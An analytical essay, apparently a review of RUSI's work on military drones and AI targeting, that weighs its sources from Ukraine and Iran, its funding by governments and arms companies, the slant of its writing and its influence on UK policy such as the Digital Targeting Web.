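The argument in Urbanski's guest piece on China depends on uncrewed systems doing most of the fighting in the next conventional war. Most of his evidence is about production. China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, against 32,200 in the United States, and it makes at least 90% of the permanent magnets in drone motors. Ukraine built about 4 million drones and robotic systems in 2025, while by mid-2026 the Pentagon had received fewer than 3,000 of the 22,320 it had ordered under one programme. This is a strong case that China could outbuild its rivals. But mass-producing piloted drones does not solve the problem that still requires people to aim the Sky Sentinel, and Urbanski offers little evidence that China has solved it.

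### Long-range strikes and low-altitude airspace

The Journal's main study of drones in this war, Plichta's *Precise mass in action* (2025), examines Ukraine's long-range strikes on Russian military and industrial sites with one-way attack drones between June 2022 and January 2025. Plichta found that the drones were vulnerable to air defence but still did Russia severe harm. Other scholars had concentrated on a few types of drone and assumed that defenders could easily shoot them down.

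Attackers can lose most of their drones and still cost the defender more than they spend, provided the few that get through hit something expensive. Defenders also have to pay for interceptors and spread them across a huge country. These costs are hard to measure because Russia has reason to hide damage and Ukraine to advertise it. A burning refinery is also much easier to document than a drone that came down in a field, so public records probably make such a campaign look more efficient than it is.

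Later events support his conclusion. In *Ukraine Has Imposed a Kerosene Shortage on Russia*, a RUSI Guest Commentary of October 2026, Stanimir Dobrev reported that strikes on refineries had left more than a third of Russia's international airports with fuel supply problems. Some light aircraft were running on car petrol. The strikes didn't require drones to choose their own targets, because a refinery doesn't move and a planner can enter its coordinates before launch.

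In *Liminal UAV Warfare*, Weller, Janke and colleagues (2025) study the "air littoral", the airspace below about 10,000 feet where small drones operate. Their Journal article is a classification rather than a field study, and it sorts drones by whether they are armed, how they are guided, how they are made, whether they are reusable and whether they fly alone or in swarms. Separating weapons from guidance is helpful because whether a drone is armed does not determine whether it has a pilot. They also note that today's mass attacks lack intelligent coordination, and they treat true AI swarms as a future development.

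However, they call Iran's Shahed 136 a single-use FPV quadcopter. It is a fixed-wing drone that normally flies to coordinates set before launch. The mistake matters because the article is about categories, and peer review didn't catch it.

### How far to trust wartime sources

Researchers in Ukraine depend on the armed forces for access, and they tend to meet the most inventive units. Soldiers know that foreign readers may influence aid, which gives them a reason to praise what works or exaggerate what they lack. For his 2025 paper, Watling interviewed members of two pioneering brigades and three assault formations, according to UNITED24 Media, an outlet backed by the Ukrainian government. Such interviews are useful for learning what is possible, but they are poor evidence of what an average brigade does.

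Other institutes face the same problem. The French think tank Ifri (2026) used field interviews and open sources to study the war's technology, and a Ukrainian colonel gave feedback on the draft. Such feedback catches mistakes, but it can also let one side shape the account. If RUSI and Ifri agree, that may be partly because they spoke to similar people. GovAI's findings are a more independent check on Sylvia because they are based largely on the limits of models and chips.

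Technicians told Sylvia that Ukraine's robot gun barely works in the mode where it shoots down drones by itself. Their account is believable because Ukraine has good reason to advertise that ability.

### Targeting in Iran

RUSI's authors had no comparable view of the war in Iran. Hüsch, Joshi and Sylvia relied on public reporting for their April 2026 Commentary, *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*. They begin with the claim that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, a pace they say humans alone could not achieve.

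That is one target every 86 seconds, but staff may not have chosen or checked targets at that speed. A military can prepare a target list months before a war and strike everything on it in one day. The number of targets that staff added or changed after the fighting began, and the time they spent on each, would be better evidence of AI's influence.

The paper cites reports that the military used Anthropic's Claude within Palantir's Maven system. AI tools in Maven can help with nearly every step of the targeting cycle, from combining intelligence to assessing the damage after a strike, but the paper doesn't specify which steps involved Claude. This matters because a poor summary of a report and a wrong estimate of civilian deaths are very different failures. The paper acknowledges that the degree of human oversight "remains unclear".

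The worst known error was a US strike on a school in Minab that killed nearly 200 civilians, apparently because of faulty historical data. Hüsch, Joshi and Sylvia attribute it not to a machine but to people who didn't check intelligence diligently, a failure probably made worse by cuts to the offices that work to reduce civilian harm. They also think AI tools were almost certainly used to track or model the target, or to choose the weapon.

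This is right about responsibility, because software can't stand trial and commanders shouldn't be able to blame it for a strike they ordered. It is much less convincing as an account of the cause. The same authors warn that when people and machines work at different speeds, the technology may drive human decisions. If that happened at Minab, people failed to check the data partly because of the pace the software made possible.

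Suppose an analyst needs an hour to check one target's records properly. Checking a thousand targets in one eight-hour shift would then take 125 analysts. If commanders have only 20, they must either strike fewer targets or check less carefully. If an analyst then misses an old record, that is a human error, but one the commanders made likely when they set the pace.

Investigators could determine which explanation fits if they knew how old the record was, whether the software warned anyone about it, how long the reviewer spent on the target and whether the reviewer could have delayed the strike. Evidence that the reviewer had a day and ignored a warning would support the paper's verdict, while evidence that the reviewer had two minutes and saw no warning would support its concern about speed. Public reporting doesn't settle this, so the paper should have left the cause open.

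The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon raises the related problem of how hard it is to remove a model once the military relies on it. Hüsch, Joshi and Sylvia note that Anthropic was the first to deploy its AI in classified systems. The Pentagon had other suppliers, having awarded contracts worth $800 million across Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in 2025. But the authors explain that replacing Claude meant separating equipment, staff and knowledge, and that few companies understand how to make such models work in classified settings. They urge Europeans to discuss their own dependence on American companies in sensitive systems.

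## Funding, slant and use by officials

### Who pays

RUSI had an income of £16.6 million in the year to March 2025, 11% less than the year before, according to its *Annual Report of the Trustees* (2025). Research brought in 74% of it, and donations and membership subscriptions just under 10% each. Publications earned £162,665 and cost £692,066, so RUSI's other income subsidises its publishing.

RUSI's accounts don't separate government funding from arms company funding, so outsiders have to estimate each share from older documents. The Charity Commission's register entry, *The Royal United Services Institute for Defence and Security Studies*, shows that RUSI received £1,572,155 from 20 government contracts or grants in 2023–24, about 8% of its income. That figure probably leaves out foreign governments, which give RUSI a good deal of money.

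The Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT, 2024) examined RUSI's funder list for 2022–23, which gives bands instead of exact sums. The largest funders, each giving at least £500,000, were the European Commission, the US State Department, the Foreign Office and the Drake Foundation, a private body. The British Army gave between £200,000 and £499,999. CAAT's table of other large military and industry funders lists 13 companies, including BAE Systems, Lockheed Martin UK, Palantir and Thales UK. The upper limits of their bands add up to about £1.2 million, so the companies together gave at most about 7% of RUSI's income that year.

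Governments matter more to RUSI's finances than arms companies do. But RUSI also studies subjects such as financial crime, and arms companies' money is likely to go to its military work. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a paper on the Digital Targeting Web, acknowledges funding from Fujitsu, Leonardo, Systematic and Thales. All four companies sell to armed forces.

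All four are also RUSI members. RUSI's web page *The International Churchill Society* has a members' list from January 2026 that includes BAE Systems, Palantir, Elbit Systems UK, the Ministry of Defence's Strategy Hub, NATO's military headquarters and the House of Commons Defence Committee, which is supposed to scrutinise the ministry. RUSI leaves some military and civil service members off the list for security reasons. Membership is weak evidence of bias and better evidence of who meets whom, since the list also includes the Chinese embassy and the International Committee of the Red Cross.

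RUSI's leaders come largely from government and the armed forces. Its trustees in 2025 included General Sir Nick Carter, a former head of the armed forces; Sir Alex Younger, a former head of MI6; and two former home secretaries.

### The criticism and RUSI's reply

Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT) argues that funding think tanks gives arms companies "soft influence". Few organisations specialise in defence, so journalists repeatedly ask the same ones for comment, often without telling the audience who funds them. Declassified UK, a news site critical of British foreign policy, looked at 336 British press articles that cited RUSI over two years and found that none mentioned its funders. It also judged that RUSI's staff overwhelmingly take the government's side and that the occasional critical article usually comes from an outsider. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament's *Leading British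 think tanks among those compromised by nuclear weapons firms funding* cites a survey in which RUSI was one of several institutes that confirmed taking money from nuclear arms contractors or nuclear-armed governments.

The press finding is mostly a criticism of newspapers. Declassified UK based its claim about slant on quotations it selected, and didn't count how many articles took each side.

RUSI says in *Funding* that it receives no core government funding, chooses its own research topics and rejects money that would compromise its independence. Core funding does not include payment for particular projects. The Ministry of Defence awarded RUSI a £410,500 research contract called "Army Futures" in May 2025, according to *The Royal United Services Institute for Defence and Security* on Consolidate, a database of public contracts. Consolidate also lists a £424,800 contract from the ministry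 for research and analysis in July 2023.

The claim about choosing topics also needs qualifying, because a funder that commissions research has some say over the subject, even if it has none over the conclusions. RUSI's trustees list among its main risks a weak economy that would "reduce the scope of funders to commission research". They plan to make RUSI less dependent on research income, which would reduce this influence.

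### *Trust in AI* and QinetiQ

*Trust in AI*, a June 2022 RUSI paper, is a clear example of a company helping to write RUSI's advice. Paul O'Neill, then RUSI's director of military sciences, wrote it with Christina Balis of QinetiQ, a British defence company.

Armed forces usually try to reassure people about military AI by promising "meaningful human control". Balis and O'Neill called this "no longer an adequate response" because AI was spreading and advancing so fast. They argued that more oversight of the technology would not stop people from misusing it. They wanted armed forces to build trust in five things instead: an AI system's purpose, inputs, process and outputs, and the organisation around it.

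They thought organisational change would be the hardest part. Armed forces would have to rethink training, careers, decision-making and the size and location of headquarters. They would also have to experiment more in exercises. Commanders would need to understand their "artificial teammates" well enough to challenge them.

Balis was QinetiQ's Campaign Director for Training and Mission Rehearsal, according to the company's announcement. In it, QinetiQ also listed subjects for further research, including how to "optimise and transform collective training". QinetiQ has a training business, so it stood to gain if the forces took this advice. RUSI handled this obvious interest poorly, giving O'Neill's post but not Balis's employer in the text of its web page for the paper.

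The advice on training may still be right. An officer who has never seen the software fail will probably trust it too much, and a failure during an exercise does little harm. The dismissal of human control is harder to defend, because an army needs both training in how to use a system well and a rule on when commanders may not use it at all. A supplier has much less to gain from the rule than from the training.

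In August 2026, Tollast and colleagues departed from RUSI's 2022 position by recommending "clear frameworks for meaningful human control". Companies also paid for this work, so their funding evidently doesn't commit RUSI to one position.

### Which way the writing leans

RUSI's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and National Security* describes the focus of the institute's AI work as "how to secure a strategic advantage". It adds that states can do so only if they accept that AI can be misused and have unintended effects. The fellows listed there include both Dear, who has worked for Fujitsu, and Walker of Article 36.

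RUSI's authors have criticised an ally's use of AI. *Israel's Targeting AI*, a Commentary of February 2024, noted that Israeli military lawyers must sign off every target and that officers have a good idea of what each strike will do. It argued that responsibility therefore lay with the people who had knowingly approved strikes that killed or injured tens of thousands of civilians, and not with the software. A second Commentary a few months later, *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, concluded that Israel had used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

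The April 2026 Commentary on Iran, by Hüsch, Joshi and Sylvia, was blunter and referred to Israel's "genocidal campaign on Gaza". RUSI published the phrase even though the British government had said in September 2025 that it had not concluded Israel was committing genocide. The three also argued that blaming individuals after a bad strike is not enough, and that senior officers should know how accurate software is when it estimates whether the expected civilian harm is excessive for the military gain. All three are RUSI research fellows, so the piece is an exception to Declassified UK's rule that criticism comes from outsiders.

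The same people can sound quite different in the press. Early in the Iran war, the Guardian quoted Joshi stressing that AI makes decision-makers more productive and efficient, a quotation reproduced in RUSI's *Iran war heralds era of AI-powered bombing quicker than ‘speed of thought’* (2026). Eight days later Sylvia told The National that "you don't put speed over humanity", as quoted in RUSI's *AI at war in Iran* (2026).

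Eleven pieces from RUSI's various outlets can be sorted by their main message:

| Main message | Pieces |
|---|---|
| The West needs more military AI, or must change to use it well | Lewis on the Pentagon and technology companies (2019); *Trust in AI* (2022); Urbanski on China (2026) |
| AI is less useful, or less proven, than its supporters claim | Roberts on the 2018 conference; Walker and Schwarz's podcast; Sylvia on Ukraine (2026) |
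| Governments must set rules, keep safeguards or hold people to account | Firlej on British rules (2023); the February and later articles on Gaza (2024); Hüsch, Joshi and Sylvia on Iran (2026); Tollast and colleagues on targeting (2026) |

The sample isn't random, and some pieces could fit in two rows. But the first row isn't the longest, which it should be if arms companies were buying RUSI's conclusions.

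The authors' assumptions are stronger evidence of a slant. Most assume that Britain and its allies will fight with AI, and ask how to do it well or lawfully. Drone Wars UK, a campaign group, asks whether Britain should have AI weapons at all. Its 2018 report *Off the Leash* traced British public money to research on autonomous drones, although the ministry had said it had no plans for them. ForcesWatch studies the military's influence on civilian life. CAAT quotes it as calling the Armed Forces Parliamentary Scheme, in which arms companies pay for MPs to spend time with the forces, a "military cosplay scheme".

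RUSI's authors seldom ask whether Britain should give up a useful weapon that its rivals have, or which companies profit when the armed forces adopt AI. They also say little about whether quick, easy targeting makes a government readier to start a war. Tollast and colleagues come closest, observing that Israel in Gaza and the United States and Israel in Iran struck targets at historic speed and scale, but that neither campaign has yet produced a strategic victory.

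Campaign groups also have a slant. An organisation that exists to oppose armed drones is unlikely to look hard for cases where a drone spared civilians.

### RUSI on the Digital Targeting Web

The Strategic Defence Review recommended that the Ministry of Defence deliver the Digital Targeting Web by 2027, according to the ministry's *UK to Deliver Pioneering Battlefield System* (2025). RUSI then set up a programme of work to "shape the vision, planning and implementation", according to RUSI's *The UK’s Digital Targeting Web*. RUSI criticises the project but also offers to help the ministry set measurable and achievable targets.

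RUSI's first assessment of Britain's Digital Targeting Web was sceptical. In *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web*, a Commentary of October 2025 that WiredGov reposted, RUSI pointed out that the Web was neither a project nor a programme, so it had no end state. Officials had told companies that they wanted to increase "targeting scale, pace and precision by 2030", and it was unclear what would count as keeping the promise for 2027. The teams would not get dedicated money until 2027, the year the first capability was due. In the original version, RUSI also warned of "vendor-driven distortions", meaning that suppliers might shape the work to suit their own products. The warning is awkward for RUSI because its members include many of the suppliers.

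In their August 2026 paper, Tollast and colleagues start from the British Army's ambition for one brigade to be able to defeat a Russian combined arms army, a far larger force. Such an army could present thousands of possible targets over thousands of square kilometres. Its headquarters alone would account for 40 to 45 of them, and one Russian army has 170 drone crews.

Sensors can quickly pick up radio and radar signals from hundreds of these targets, but a signal may come from a decoy, or from a headquarters in a town full of civilians. Someone then has to check with a drone or satellite, which every other unit also wants to use. Faster detection therefore moves the queue to the checking stage. Junior units that can find and hit targets at long range may also use up scarce weapons on drone crews when a railway bridge matters more.

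Tollast and colleagues' most striking evidence comes from slides that the ministry's targeting team showed to companies in March 2026. One principle was "automation by default, human by exception", and another was that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". The authors reply that checks are extra steps that take time, and can no more speed up targeting than friction can speed up a moving object.

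The comparison is a little too simple. Checks do slow things down, but staff can do some of them before the fighting starts. If lawyers have already listed the protected sites, an officer can rule out a hospital in seconds. The ministry's team may have meant only this, in which case its aim was sensible but badly worded. The principle becomes dangerous if a team drops checks it can't speed up.

Several practitioners told the authors that Britain's enemies ignore legal and ethical rules, so the delay from legal and ethical checks is an unacceptable risk on the battlefield. The paper supports the checks, but it also says that ministers will have to give up close oversight of individual strikes. In recent wars, ministers and senior officers could follow a sensitive strike through weeks of planning. With hundreds of strikes a day, mid-level and junior commanders would have to approve most of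 them, and some strikes would cause serious civilian harm. The paper says ministers "must grow accustomed" to this. A disarmament campaigner would ask whether Britain should build a system that is expected to cause such harm, but the paper doesn't address that question.

Four companies paid for the project, but the paper is not an advertisement for them. It warns readers not to expect massive increases in the number of targets, but leaves the accuracy and testing of targeting software outside its scope. This is defensible in a paper about organisation, but suppliers have most to lose on that subject. UK Defence Journal named all four companies when it reported on the paper, so readers could at least find out who paid.

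### Access, citation and adoption

RUSI clearly has access to officials. The head of the armed forces gives its Annual Defence Lecture, and its staff brief senior officials in private. The head of the Army has had a visiting fellow at RUSI, Major Laurence Thomson, who wrote the article *Digital Targeting Web* with two RUSI researchers, Tollast and Sylvia. *Royal United Services Institute (RUSI)*, an entry in the UK Parliament's committee database, lists positions at RUSI from research analyst to former director general. It names no inquiry, so it doesn't show that the committees on defence or on AI in weapons took RUSI's advice about AI.

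Access improves the research, since without it Tollast and colleagues might never have seen the slides. But authors may soften their criticism to keep being invited, and outsiders can rarely tell when that happens.

The firmest link between RUSI's AI research and an official body is a study commissioned by GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Alexander Babuta, Marion Oswald and Ardi Janjeva published it in April 2020 as *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security*. They reviewed the literature and consulted people in the security agencies, police, companies, universities, the legal profession and civil society. They found that AI could help with administration, cyber security and intelligence analysis, but none of the uses they identified could replace human judgement. They expected software that tries to predict an individual's behaviour to be of limited value in assessing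 threats, and called for more guidance written for the security sector.

The finding on prediction must have been unwelcome to anyone selling such software. But the commission proves only that GCHQ wanted advice. The public can't check how much of that advice the agencies followed, because they keep most of their practice secret.

It is hardest to show that officials adopted RUSI's ideas, because RUSI and the government often agree for unrelated reasons. In *Trust in AI*, Balis and O'Neill wanted to move beyond the phrase "meaningful human control", and the government also prefers a looser one, "context-appropriate human involvement". But according to QinetiQ's announcement, the government's Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy came out the week before the paper. The looser phrase appeared in a policy document issued alongside the strategy, so the published paper came too late to shape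 either document.

The timetable for the Digital Targeting Web is just as ambiguous. RUSI complained in October 2025 that the outcomes were unclear. UK Defence Journal's *UK Digital Targeting Web minimum product due this year* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a defence minister, Luke Pollard, told Parliament the first elements would arrive that year. Answering a Conservative MP's question, he added that nobody should view the Web as a traditional procurement programme. So the government gave a date but kept the vagueness that RUSI had criticised. In May, POST, Parliament's research office for science and technology, still described the Web as a series of connected systems with first deliveries due in 2026.

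RUSI's reports from Ukraine may have helped create the demand for the Web. But a defence official told Rozouvan (2025), in *UK SDR 2025*, that the idea came from lessons of Ukraine, Gaza and other conflicts. The ministry has its own people studying those wars, and they could have reached the same view without reading RUSI.

Firlej's call for British rules on AI in weapons had no visible effect on policy. A House of Lords committee agreed with part of the call in December 2023, when it asked the government to lead on regulation and to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons. The government has declined to adopt one.

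Most of the evidence from abroad shows that foreign governments and NATO have contact with RUSI. The US State Department funds RUSI, and NATO's military headquarters and the Ukrainian embassy are members. UNITED24 Media, which the Ukrainian government backs, has reported Watling's findings. None of this shows that an allied government changed its policy on military AI because of something RUSI published.

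The March 2026 slides are a better test of RUSI's influence than any of these. RUSI has publicly criticised a sentence in them about safeguards accelerating tempo. If the ministry rewrites that sentence and cites RUSI's reasons, RUSI can reasonably claim credit.
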